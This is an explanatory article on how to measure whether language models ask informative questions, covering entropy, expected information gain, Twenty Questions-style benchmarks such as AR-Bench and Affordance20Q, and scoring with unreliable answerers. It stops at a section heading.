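# Measuring whether language models choose informative questions under uncertainty

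## What makes a question informative

In Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Psychologists have used versions of the game since the 1960s to study how children and adults look for information. More recently, researchers have had large language models play it, because these models often lack a fact that they need and could ask for. Some questions narrow the possibilities much faster than others, and researchers can use the game to measure the difference.

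In an example guessing game, one player asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, which is equally likely to be any of 16. The candidates are the animals that fit all the answers so far, so there are 16 at the start. Eight of the animals can fly, four live in water, and one of those four is an otter. "Can it fly?" leaves eight candidates whatever the answer. "Does it live in water?" leaves four after a yes and 12 after a no. "Is it the otter?" leaves one after a yes and 15 after a no.

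### Entropy and expected information gain

Comparing the three questions requires a measure of uncertainty. The Questioner's belief is the probability that the Questioner gives to each candidate at a given moment, here 1/16 apiece. Entropy condenses a belief into one number, in bits:

H = −Σ P(c) × log₂ P(c)

The sum runs over all candidates c. When N candidates are equally likely, the formula gives log₂ N bits of uncertainty, so halving the number of candidates removes one bit. For example, the uncertainty is 4 bits with 16 candidates, 3 bits with 8, and 0 bits with 1.

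If the Target does live in water, the reply cuts the candidate set from 16 to four and the entropy from 4 bits to 2. That fall of 2 bits is the realised information gain. The Questioner cannot know it when choosing the question, because it depends on the reply. The Questioner can, however, work out the average over the possible replies, weighting each by its probability. This average is the expected information gain, or EIG:

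EIG(q) = H − Σ P(a | q) × H(a)

Here H is the current entropy, P(a | q) is the probability of receiving answer a to question q, and H(a) is the entropy remaining after that answer. For the question about water, the calculation is 4 − (1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 3.585), or 0.81 bits.

| Question | Split | Gain after a yes (bits) | Gain after a no (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it fly? | 8 / 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
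| Does it live in water? | 4 / 12 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Is it the otter? | 1 / 15 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Naming the otter offers the largest prize in the table, but 15 times out of 16 it brings almost nothing.

Only questions with two possible answers are limited to 1 bit. In *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula to questions about hidden ships in the board game Battleship, where a player may also ask "What is the top-left corner of the red ship?" That question has many possible answers and can yield well over 1 bit, so scores from a game that allows open questions can't be compared with scores from a yes/no game.

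When the Target completely determines the reply, a question's EIG equals the entropy of its answer, as Nelson, Meder and Jones (2018) show in *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search*. The best question is then the one whose answer the Questioner is least able to predict, and a question whose answer the Questioner already knows has an EIG of zero. The equality fails if the reply also depends on chance. For example, the result of a coin toss is unpredictable but gives no information about the animal.

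Bayes' rule describes how an answer changes the belief:

P(c | a) = P(a | c) × P(c) / Σ P(a | c′) × P(c′)

The new probability of candidate c is its old probability times the chance of hearing answer a if c were the Target, divided by the sum of these products over all candidates c′ so that the probabilities add up to 1. After a no to "Does it live in water?", the four water animals have a likelihood of 0, so their probability becomes 0. Each of the other 12 goes from 1/16 to (1 × 1/16) / (12/16), which is 1/12.

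With a reliable Answerer, then, the rule amounts to eliminating candidates. When the Answerer sometimes makes mistakes, the rule changes the candidates' probabilities without eliminating any. If replies are correct nine times in ten, a yes to "Can it fly?" raises the probability of each flying animal from 6.25% to 11.25% and lowers that of each other animal to 1.25%. The question's EIG falls from 1 bit to 0.53.

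### The floor, and why the best question now may not belong to the best plan

The Questioner starts with 4 bits of uncertainty, and each yes/no question can remove at most 1 bit on average, so no strategy can identify the Target in fewer than four questions on average. Counting gives the same limit, because three yes/no replies can form only eight different sequences, too few to tell 16 animals apart. For N equally likely candidates, the average is at least log₂ N questions, though a lucky guess can end a single game sooner. A Questioner who names the animals one after another will sometimes succeed on the first question, but will need 8.4 questions on average.

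When candidates are not equally likely, the entropy of the starting belief replaces log₂ N as the lower bound on the average number of questions. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) sets out the classical result that, if the Questioner may ask about any group of candidates, the best strategy needs on average at least the entropy and less than one question more. That strategy follows a Huffman code, a data-compression method that gives likelier items shorter sequences of yes and no. With 20 equally likely animals, for instance, the lower bound is 4.32 questions and the best achievable average is 4.4, because 20 animals cannot be repeatedly split into equal halves until one remains.

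A greedy Questioner picks the question with the highest EIG at each turn, without planning later ones. If the candidates are equally likely and the Questioner may ask about any group of them, greedy choices also produce the shortest search. Most games permit fewer questions, and greedy choices can then make the search longer than necessary. Nelson and his co-authors constructed a case with eight cartoon monsters, where the Questioner may use only 11 of the 127 possible ways to divide them in two. Asking about shape splits the monsters 4/4 and gives 1 bit, while asking about colour splits them 3/5 and gives 0.95 bits. But a search that starts with shape takes 3.25 questions on average, compared with 3.125 for one that starts with colour.

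The first question affects how evenly the next one can split the remaining monsters. Shape overlaps with the other features, so once the Questioner knows it, the best next question can only split the four remaining monsters into groups of one and three. After a question about colour, the larger group has five monsters, which another question can still split into groups of two and three.

An eighth of a question is a small loss, and the case is not typical. Nelson and colleagues generated about a million random games with up to 18 items and checked whether the greedy first question belonged to a best plan. It always did when there were fewer than eight items, or fewer than three features that divide the items into groups of at least two. Greedy choice failed most often when features were correlated and some were much more common than others. In the hardest condition, with 18 items, the greedy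 first question was not part of a best plan in 10% of games. Failures became more frequent as items were added, and Nelson and colleagues expect this to continue in larger games.

Computing the best plan, known as optimal play, is feasible for small games but quickly becomes impractical as games grow. *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation* (2019) credits Hyafil and Rivest with the 1976 proof that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Greedy choice is guaranteed to average within a factor of the best plan that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 16 candidates, the version of the bound that Nelson's group gives allows greedy choice to average up to 3.8 times as many questions as the best plan. This bound is loose, so the simulations are better evidence that greedy choice usually does well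 in small games.

### Where the measure comes from

Claude Shannon introduced entropy into the theory of communication in 1948. The statistician Dennis Lindley then applied it to experiments, which are in effect questions about nature. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), he proposed judging an experiment by the information it adds to what the experimenter already knows. Statisticians still use this measure, often called mutual information, to choose which experiment to run.

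Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to settle a decision. Questions can rank differently under the two aims. Suppose the Questioner may ask one question about the 16 animals and must then name the Target. After "Can it fly?" the chance of naming it correctly is 1 in 8. After "Is it the otter?" the chance is also 1 in 8, because the reply is yes in one case in 16 and a guess among the other 15 animals succeeds in one more. Nelson and his colleagues prove that this holds for every question that eliminates anything. An even split has an advantage only when further questions follow. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits Bernardo with later giving the measure a basis in decision theory, in 1979.

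MacKay (1992) brought the idea to machine learning in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, which is about how a learning system should choose the next data point to request. MacKay also pointed out that all such measures assume the set of hypotheses is correct, which may be their main weakness. In the game, this means assuming the Target is one of the 16 animals. If it is some other animal, even four questions that each halve the set will lead to a wrong answer.

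Psychologists at first sorted questions by type and did not calculate their value. The usual scheme separates constraint-seeking questions, about a feature that several candidates share, from hypothesis-scanning questions, about a single candidate. *How basic-level objects facilitate question-asking in a categorization task* (Ruggeri and Feufel, 2015) traces this scheme to work by Mosher and Hornsby in 1966. Plainer names for the two types are dividing questions and guesses. A guess can be worded like a dividing question. If the dog is the only candidate that barks, "Does it bark?" eliminates as many candidates as "Is it the dog?"

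*How to Help Young Children Ask Better Questions?* (Ruggeri, Walker and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which about 95% of preschoolers' questions were guesses, and other studies in which fifth graders asked dividing questions 80% of the time. The gap between children and adults may be smaller than these figures suggest. Of the two experiments in *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, one found no evidence that adults' questions were more informative than children's, and the other found only a small difference.

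The type of a question is only a rough guide to its value. When two candidates remain, no question is better than a guess. A guess can also be the best question when one candidate is much more probable than the others. Suppose the otter has a probability of one half and the other 15 animals share the rest equally. "Is it the otter?" yields a full bit, while a question that splits the animals into two groups of eight yields 0.84 bits, because the group with the otter is much more likely to contain the answer. Dagan and colleagues turned this into a rule for ordered candidates, such as numbers or names. The Questioner guesses the most probable candidate if its probability exceeds 0.3, and otherwise splits the list where the two sides are closest to equally probable. They proved that the average number of questions under this rule exceeds the entropy by at most one.

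Dividing questions also vary in how informative they are, whether people or models ask them. In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) sorted questions from Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, into the same two types. In one set of games with eight candidates each, slightly more than half of the model's questions were dividing questions. These averaged only 0.42 bits out of a possible 1, so counting types alone would have overstated how informative the model's questions were.

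### Why it matters for assistants

*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) lists constraints, preferences and files among the things that users leave out when they ask an assistant for help. The assistant can then fall back on a default and risk being wrong, or it can ask. Asking uses computation, delays the result and takes effort from the user, so Dutta et al. consider a question worthwhile only when its expected information gain outweighs these burdens, with both measured on a common scale.

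The information also has to bear on the task. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes what statisticians call nuisance parameters, which are quantities that a model needs but that the experimenter has no interest in learning about. Similarly, if every possible purpose would lead to the same report, an assistant that asks what the report is for reduces its uncertainty but wastes the user's time, because the answer won't change the report.

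A request can involve as much uncertainty as the game with the animals. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document without saying whether it should be short or long, plain or technical, in prose or in bullet points, with or without figures. If every combination is equally likely, the request has 16 readings and 4 bits of entropy. Asking about one of the four choices yields 1 bit, while describing a complete version and asking whether the user wants it yields 0.34 bits if the reply is only yes or no. In real requests, some readings are usually far more common than others, and the model may then be able to use a sensible default without asking.

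But when several readings really are plausible, an assistant that asks weak questions must either guess or ask more than the user will tolerate. Suppose the user will answer only three questions. An assistant that asks about three of the four choices has two readings left and picks the right one half the time, while one that proposes three complete versions ends up with the right one a quarter of the time.

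## Choosing the target, the candidates and the answerer

To turn the animal game into a test, a researcher must decide what the Target can be, what the model knows about the candidates, which questions it may ask, who replies and how many questions it gets. These decisions determine what a score means. A model may lose because it asks weak questions, but also because it never thought of the Target, received a wrong reply or misread a correct one. It may also win without asking useful questions if the Target is easy to guess.

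### The candidates and the questions

The simplest design is to show the model the full list of candidates. If the tester also knows the correct answer to each question for each candidate, they can calculate every question's EIG exactly. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the model receives only a category and has to supply the candidates from memory. This is closer to ordinary use, because users don't give an assistant a list of everything they might mean. But a model that doesn't think of otters can't look for a question that separates them from beavers, and the tester can't easily tell this gap in knowledge from weak questioning.

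The model may pick its questions from a menu or write its own. With a menu, such as the fixed table of yes/no attributes that Dutta and colleagues use, every question has a known reply and a known value. Writing a good question is harder. The methods in *Game of Thought* (2026) all needed two to three more turns than log₂ N because, according to the paper, it can be hard to phrase a natural question that splits the candidates evenly. A menu removes this difficulty, so a model can do well on a menu test and still write poor questions.

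### The replies and the budget

Yes/no replies limit each question to 1 bit, which makes scores easy to interpret. Allowing a third reply raises the limit to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. Three such replies could in principle tell 16 animals apart, so log₂ N is no longer the minimum number of questions. In *Re-Search* (2026), a model reads a research problem from a published paper and tries to work out the paper's solution by asking another model questions, which can be answered yes, no or unknown. A free-text reply can carry far more information, but somebody then has to judge which candidates it ruled out.

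The question budget can be exact or generous. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) allows exactly log₂ N questions, so later questions cannot make up for one worth less than 1 bit. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) allows slightly more than the minimum, with eight questions for 100 characters in a version of Guess Who?. Under a tight budget, the win rate measures efficiency, although one unlucky split or wrong reply can lose the game. Under a generous budget, a tester also has to count the questions. For example, a player with 20 questions for 16 animals can win every game by naming the animals one by one.

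### Guessable targets

Medical cases show how much of a score can come from guessing. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) converted two sets of multiple-choice medical questions into conversations. The model sees the patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with the question and its options, and a simulated patient holds the rest of the record. On the larger set, GPT-3.5 chose the right option in 55.8% of cases with the full record, 45.6% with only the opening information, and 36.7% with no information about the patient.

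Newer models guess better from the opening information alone. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking without letting it ask questions. It answered 58% to 69% correctly from the opening information, depending on the set, and 86% to 91% from the full record. A model could therefore score 60% on these cases without asking a useful question. Only the 22 to 28 points between the two scores depend on information that the model could have asked for.

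Li and colleagues avoided this trap by also reporting accuracy without questions. When models could choose between asking and answering, their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they answered at once, and in most cases they asked nothing. The best version of the system made the model rate its confidence, give reasons and repeat the judgement before deciding whether to ask, which brought GPT-3.5 to 50.2%. The questions added about five points to that score, but without the baseline a reader might credit them with all of it.

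Huang and colleagues propose a stronger remedy by testing every possible Target of the same problem. In their example, a player who knows only that an animal can swim has four candidates: shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle. The tester runs four games with the same opening information and a different Target in each. A model that always answers "dolphin" wins one game in four, however common dolphins are in its training data. In the logic part of their test suite, MT-InfoSeek, 600 problems produce 1,200 games, so that each statement is true in one game and false in another. Their arithmetic problems have only one game each, but a numerical answer is harder to guess.

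The remedy requires a tester who can work out the correct replies for every Target, which is easy in a logic problem but hard for a real patient's record. It also removes an advantage that a model may deserve, because a doctor should consider how common each disease is, and a test that gives every disease equal weight does not reward this. Such a test is a better measure of how well a model searches for information than of how well it would perform in practice.

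### Who replies

A lookup table always gives the same reply to a given question, but it covers only the questions its author foresaw. In *AFFORDANCE 20Q*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 373,060 questions that models asked about the physical properties of hidden objects. They report that the 20 most frequent questions make up 10.2% of the total, but the counts in their table add up to 56%. Even if 56% is correct, a lookup table with those 20 entries would leave 44% of the questions without a reply.

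A program can calculate replies to a wider range of questions, as long as the questions have a fixed form. It can also follow a policy for choosing among replies when several are consistent with the Target. Huang and colleagues wrote an adversarial program that chooses the reply that leaves the most outcomes open, a cooperative one that chooses the most revealing reply, and one that chooses at random. They used the adversarial program in their main experiments so that models could not benefit from helpful replies. When they reran gene regulation problems with four models, the cooperative program produced the highest scores, but models still did worse as the number of missing facts grew, whichever program replied.

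Free questions usually require a language model as the Answerer, and it can make mistakes. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a patient's record and let it reply directly, the record supported only 55.9% of the statements in its replies. This rose to 89.1% when the model had to select its reply from a list of separate facts. Huang and colleagues checked 200 replies from model Answerers in a clinical test and found that 7% clearly matched the question to a related but wrong fact, such as treating a question about the type of hair loss as one about its duration.

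The Answerer's accuracy also depends on who writes the questions. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, tested Llama-3.1-405B as an Answerer for puzzles. It correctly answered 96% of 200 questions from GPT-4o but only 84% of questions from human players, which were more ambiguous. Comparisons between people and models can therefore disadvantage people when a model answers both.

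Small error rates add up over a long game. The Answerer in Jiang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-14B, agreed with human labels on 93.4% of 300 questions. If errors are independent, a game of 17 questions then has a 69% chance of containing at least one wrong reply. Replacing Qwen3-14B with GPT-5, which agreed on 95.5%, changed the success rates of six models by at most 2.6 points, and only the two lowest-scoring models swapped ranks. This is good evidence that the ranking depends little on which of the two models replies. It is weaker evidence that wrong replies do no harm, because more than half of 17-question games would still contain one at GPT-5's error rate.

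People can interpret unusual wording, but Zhou and colleagues considered human answerers too expensive for large tests of this kind. People also disagree with one another. Jiang and colleagues found that when three people judged what various objects could do, pairs of them agreed on 90.9% of cases on average.

Some tests let the Answerer reply "cannot say", and the tester has to decide what this means. Suppose a hen is among the candidates and the model asks "Can it fly?" If the Answerer replies "cannot say" because neither yes nor no fits the Target, the hen becomes more probable, and the tester should treat the reply as a third answer when applying Bayes' rule. If the Answerer gives the same reply because a patient's record omits vaccinations, it gives no information about the diagnosis, so the belief should stay the same, although the question still counts against the budget. It helps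 to use different words for the two cases.

Models do not always handle "cannot say" replies well. Li and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about two percentage points when they deleted unanswerable questions from the conversation before the model chose its answer. Forbidding the reply also has a drawback. Jiang and colleagues' Answerer had to reply yes or no, and its agreement with people fell to 84.8% on questions about size, such as whether an object is larger than a shoebox.

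### AR-Bench: three games with different rules

Zhou and colleagues combined three games in a benchmark called AR-Bench, with 100 test puzzles per game and 25 rounds per puzzle:

- **Detective cases.** The model questions five murder suspects, one at a time, and then names the murderer. Llama-3.1-405B plays the suspects, who each have a role that helps or hinders the detective, and replies in free text. A random guess succeeds 20% of the time.
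- **Situation puzzles.** The model has to explain an odd event, such as the arrival of a letter that a woman dated a week after her own funeral. It asks yes/no questions, and there is no list of possible explanations. Llama-3.1-405B replies here too.
- **Number guessing.** The Target is a four-digit number with no repeated digit. After each guess, a program reports how many digits are correct and in the right place, and how many are correct but in the wrong place.

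The number game has 5,040 candidates, or 12.3 bits of uncertainty. Each guess has 14 possible replies, so a reply can carry at most 3.8 bits. Any strategy therefore needs at least 3.2 guesses on average, which makes a budget of 25 guesses generous.

| Player | Detective cases (% correct) | Situation puzzles (text overlap, 0–100) | Number guessing (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 80 | 67 | 100 |
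| GPT-4o | 54 | 63 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 41 | 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 57 | 49 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43 | 55 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40 | 54 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 43 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12 | 51 | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 19 | 34 | 0 |

The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores don't show how current models perform. The human scores come from a small trial. The number game gives the clearest result, because the program makes no errors and a lucky guess is very unlikely. But a loss does not prove that the guesses were uninformative. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had misunderstood the feedback in 61% of the games it lost. Increasing the number of rounds from 25 to 100 raised Llama-3.1-70B's score only from 8% to 18%.

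GPT-4o-mini's eight-point lead over GPT-4o in the detective cases could easily be chance, since there were only 100 cases. Zhou and colleagues also measured progress directly, by checking how many of each puzzle's key questions the conversation had answered. After 25 rounds, GPT-4o had answers to 51.2% of the key questions in the detective cases and 44.0% in the situation puzzles. Progress slowed over time. Averaged across models and games, the share of key questions answered rose by 7.7 points between rounds 5 and 10, but by only 2.5 points between rounds 20 and 25.

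The scores for situation puzzles are the least reliable, because they measure which text characters an explanation shares with the official solution. Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) point out in *BALAR* that a random rearrangement of the right characters can get full marks. GPT-4o's score of 63, against 67 for people, is therefore poor evidence that the two performed similarly. Echarghaoui and colleagues judged explanations by their meaning instead. With a separate program choosing the questions, QwQ-32B solved 71% of the situation puzzles and 51% of the detective cases, compared with 52% and 46% for Qwen2.5-32B. These results can't be compared with those in the table, because the study also used a different Answerer.

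### Affordance20Q: why reducing uncertainty was not enough

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, Affordance20Q, hides an object and shows the model eight affordances, which are things an object can do or that someone can do with it, such as storing liquid or piercing. The Target is the one the object has. The model may ask up to 20 yes/no questions about material, shape, size and surface, and gets one guess. The test has 1,009 games with 454 objects and 59 affordances, and each affordance is the Target about equally often.

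Jiang and colleagues kept the object's name secret because models could otherwise recall its uses. When the researchers revealed the name and allowed no questions, models chose the right affordance in 54.6% to 75.6% of a sample of games. Four models that had just solved a game with the name hidden could name the object less than 10% of the time.

| Player | Success (%) | Average questions in solved games |
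|---|---|---|
| Informed optimum | 100 | 2.5 |
| People | 64.2 | 10.7 |
| Entropy rule | 51.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3 | 16.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 | 14.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 34.9 | 17.2 |
| Eight open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters | 14.9–27.4 | 8.6–18.6 |
| The same 20 questions every time | 24.8 | 20 |
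| GPT-5-mini | 22.8 | 16.9 |
| Random guess | 12.5 | 0 |

The entropy rule always selects the question that most reduces uncertainty about the eight affordances. It beat every model tested and used about a quarter as many questions as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it failed in almost half the games.

The informed optimum never failed, but no real Questioner could use its method, which uses the Target's identity to pick the question that raises the Target's probability most. Without that information, a Questioner would need at least three yes/no questions on average to always identify the right one of eight equally likely candidates, while the optimum needed only 2.5. Part of the gap between 51.2% and 100% therefore comes from the optimum's access to the Target's identity.

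The entropy rule also worked from an imperfect belief. Jiang and colleagues represented each affordance by ten typical objects and calculated its probability from the share that fitted the replies. Suppose the hidden object is a steel bowl, which floats, but most of the objects that represent floating are made of wood or plastic. A yes to "Is it made of metal?" then reduces the entropy but moves the belief away from the truth. The rule guesses once an affordance reaches a probability of 0.9. Jiang and colleagues report that its belief often settled on the wrong affordance. MacKay pointed out this weakness in 1992. The calculation takes the hypotheses for granted, so a fall in entropy shows that the belief has become more concentrated, but not that it has concentrated on the Target.

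People used more than twice as many questions as the entropy rule and were right more often. They also found the game difficult. After about ten questions, many chose among the last two or three candidates, and some said they could not think of a question to tell those candidates apart. The models' questions yielded useful information in the first five turns and very little afterwards.

The models' scores also depended on whether their questions were allowed and on how much they knew about objects. A checking program rejected questions about an object's function or category, or about several properties at once, and a model lost the game after three rejections in a row. GPT-5-mini lost 36.4% of its games this way, and without those losses its success rate would have been 35.8%. When Jiang and colleagues gave models written rules about the physical properties that affordances require, the eight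 smaller open models improved by 4 to 15 points. Most of the stronger models got worse, because the rules covered only some affordances and biased the models towards those.

The table below lists the main choices in designing a test, with the conclusions that each one permits.

| Choice | What the tester can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the candidates | How well it narrows a known list | Whether it could think of the candidates itself |
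| Candidates come from memory | How well the whole search works | Whether the model lacked knowledge or asked weak questions |
| Menu of questions | Whether it picks the best one available | Whether it could write a good one |
| Free questions | Whether it can write useful questions | Whether the Answerer understood them |
| Yes/no replies | How close each question comes to 1 bit | How the model handles vaguer replies |
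| Free-text replies | How well it does in conversation | How much each reply ruled out |
| Exactly log₂ N questions | Whether it searches efficiently | Whether one slip or many caused a loss |
| Generous budget | Whether it gets there eventually | Its efficiency, unless the tester counts questions |
| One Target per problem | How often it is right | Whether its questions contributed |
| Every possible Target | Whether it can do better than a favourite guess | How well it uses real frequencies |
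| Table or program replies | That wrong replies did not cause the losses | How it copes with human replies |
| Model replies | How it does with free questions, given a measured error rate | Which losses came from wrong replies |
| Person replies | How it does with realistic replies | Whether another person would reply alike |

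## Calculating how informative a question is

Whether a model wins depends on luck, the Answerer and how well the model interprets replies, so to judge its questions, a tester has to score them one at a time. Scoring a question requires the probability of each candidate and the probability of each reply if that candidate were the Target. The tester can calculate both exactly in a small closed game, but has to estimate them in more open games by sampling possibilities or asking a language model.

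### Counting candidates

With a list of candidates and a table of correct replies, scoring a question only takes counting. Let p be the share of the remaining candidates for which the answer is yes, or their total probability if they are not equally likely. The question's EIG is then the entropy of a yes/no outcome with chance p:

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

For "Does it live in water?", p is 4/16 and H(p) is 0.81 bits, as before. After each reply, the tester removes the candidates that don't fit and counts those that remain.

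*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measures the information gain of yes/no questions in a geographical guessing game. It also examines the candidate questions that models generate in their reasoning before asking one, which helps show whether a model did not generate a good question or generated one but did not ask it.

When the model may name anything, a tester can still count candidates, but only from a substitute list. For a version of Twenty Questions with 111 everyday Targets, Huang and colleagues compiled 405 candidates that the playing model never saw. Another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, then labelled each question yes, no or "pass" for every candidate. The score depends on this list, because a question that separates two animals gets no credit for doing so if neither is on it. A second version had 200 Targets but only 188 candidates, so at least 12 Targets were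 missing from the list unless some were repeated.

### Running a question as a program

A Battleship board has too many possible ship arrangements to list, so *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* estimates EIG from a sample. It translates each question into a short Python program that takes a board and returns yes or no. It then samples boards that fit what the player has seen, gives more weight to those that agree with the replies so far, and runs the program on each. If the program returns yes for 300 of 1,000 equally weighted boards, p is about 0.3 and the EIG is about 0.88 bits, with a sampling error of roughly 0.02. A question that gets the same answer on every sampled board scores zero, which makes redundant questions easy to find.

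The translation can go wrong when the question is unclear. About 5% of the 931 questions people asked in the game were vague (for example, whether a ship was "near the center"), and a program has to settle on one meaning. Another 23% depended on the earlier conversation. The method also needs a way to generate possibilities. Rules for placing ships are easy to write down, but nobody has a comparable set of rules for everything a user might mean by a request.

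### When the Answerer makes mistakes

Counting assumes that replies are correct. To allow for errors, it helps to calculate EIG from the replies instead of the candidates:

EIG(q) = entropy of the reply − average entropy of the reply once the Target is known

When the probabilities are consistent, this gives the same result as the earlier formula, because the Questioner would learn as much about the Target from the reply as about the reply from the Target.

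Suppose the Answerer errs with probability e on every question, and p is the chance that the true answer is yes. The Questioner can hear a yes because the true answer is yes and the Answerer reports it correctly, which has probability p(1 − e). They can also hear one because the true answer is no and the Answerer gets it wrong, which has probability (1 − p)e. These add up to e + (1 − 2e)p. Knowing the Target would settle the true answer but not whether the Answerer will make a mistake, so H(e) bits of uncertainty about the reply would remain. Subtracting gives

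EIG = H(e + (1 − 2e)p) − H(e)

With an error rate of 10%, H(e) is 0.469 bits, so even a 50/50 split yields only 0.531 bits. At p = 0.2, the probability of hearing yes is 0.26, and the EIG is 0.827 − 0.469, or about 0.358 bits. With a perfect Answerer, the same question would yield 0.722 bits. The table applies the formula to the three questions about animals.

| Error rate | Can it fly? (8 of 16) | Does it live in water? (4 of 16) | Is it the otter? (1 of 16) |
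|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Errors in the answers reduce the value of every question, but a guess at one animal loses a larger share of its value than a question that splits the candidates evenly. At a 10% error rate, resolving 4 bits of uncertainty takes at least seven or eight questions instead of four.

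The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which makes repeating a question look useful. If an Answerer who errs 10% of the time says yes to "Can it fly?", the formula gives asking again an EIG of 0.21 bits. But an Answerer who has misunderstood a question will probably misunderstand it again. When Huang and colleagues asked a model Answerer the same question three times, all three replies agreed 92% to 96% of the time. A tester who relies on the formula should therefore count repeated questions separately.

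Huang and colleagues use fixed weights instead of a single error rate. They multiply a candidate's probability by 0.98 if its label matches the reply, by 0.02 if the label contradicts it, and by 0.5 if the label is "pass". Under these weights, a question that splits the list evenly between yes and no scores 0.84 bits. Scores from tests with different error assumptions therefore need adjusting before comparison.

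### Unpredictable answers and model probabilities

In the last row of the table, the Answerer effectively tosses a coin, so each reply has one bit of entropy but the EIG is zero.

Ordinary questions can have the same defect. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Target is a famous man born in the 20th century. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is hard to answer even for someone who knows who the person is. To detect such questions, the method uses a language model to estimate how probable each reply would be under each candidate. It averages these probabilities over the candidates, computes the entropy of the resulting distribution, and subtracts the average entropy under the individual candidates.

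| Question | Entropy of the reply | Average entropy once the Target is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

With these illustrative figures, a tester who scores only the entropy of the reply would rate the two questions almost equally, although one is nearly worthless. Choudhury and colleagues point out that several earlier methods, including the one that Mazzaccara and colleagues used, left out the subtraction because they assumed that each candidate has a definite answer. Including the subtraction requires no further calls to the model, because both terms use the same probabilities.

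A tester could instead ask the model how probable each candidate would be after each reply. Both methods give the same EIG when the probabilities are consistent, but a language model's probabilities usually aren't. Choudhury and colleagues recommend asking the model for probabilities over whichever set is simpler. For example, estimating the chances of yes and no for one celebrity is easier than assigning probabilities to every celebrity who might fit.

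### Expected and realised gain

Realised gain depends on the reply as well as the question. "Does it live in water?" gains 2 bits after a yes and 0.415 after a no, so the same question can score almost five times higher in one game than in another. A tester who saw only a game where "Is it the otter?" happened to get a yes would rank that guess far above "Can it fly?"

Luck averages out over many games, but slowly for risky questions. The otter question's realised gain averages 0.34 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.95 bits. Even after 100 such questions, the measured average would typically be off by about 0.09 bits, more than a quarter of its true value.

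An answer can also increase entropy. Suppose the otter has a probability of one half and the other 15 animals share the rest, which makes the starting entropy 2.95 bits. A no to "Is it the otter?" leaves 15 equally likely animals and 3.91 bits, so the realised gain is −0.95 bits, although the reply eliminated the favourite. Some testers prefer to measure how far the belief has moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

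KL = Σ P_new(c) × log₂(P_new(c) / P_old(c))

This is never negative. In the example it is 1 bit, because the probability of every remaining animal doubles. With correct updating, both measures have an average over possible replies equal to the EIG, so they differ only in their values for individual replies.

Averaging realised gain over a game introduces another problem. If the Answerer is reliable and the Questioner identifies the Target among 16 equally likely animals, the realised gains always add up to 4 bits, whether the game took four questions or 15. The average per question is then 4 bits divided by the number of questions, so it correlates perfectly with the length of the game only because it is calculated from that length.

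### Comparing early and late turns

Near the end of a game, even the best question may have a low EIG because little uncertainty remains. If the Questioner is 95% sure that the Target is the otter and gives the beaver the other 5%, the remaining entropy is 0.29 bits. A question that tells the two apart removes all of that uncertainty, so its EIG is 0.29 bits, compared with 0.81 bits for "Does it live in water?" on the first turn.

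Huang and colleagues correct for this by dividing EIG by the entropy that remains before the question:

normalised EIG = EIG / current entropy

The question about otters and beavers then scores 1, and the question about water scores 0.20. One annotator, who compared pairs of questions without seeing their scores, preferred the higher-scoring question about three-quarters of the time.

Normalised scores still tend to rise during a game, even when the quality of the questions does not change. A player who starts with 16 animals and halves the remaining set with each question scores 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and finally 1. A player who names the animals one by one starts at 0.08, but also scores 1 once two animals are left. Comparing models is therefore safer when similar amounts of entropy remain. In a closed game, a tester can also divide each question's EIG by the EIG of the best available question,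 which gives perfect greedy play a score of 1 on every turn.

### GuessingGame: scoring open-ended questions

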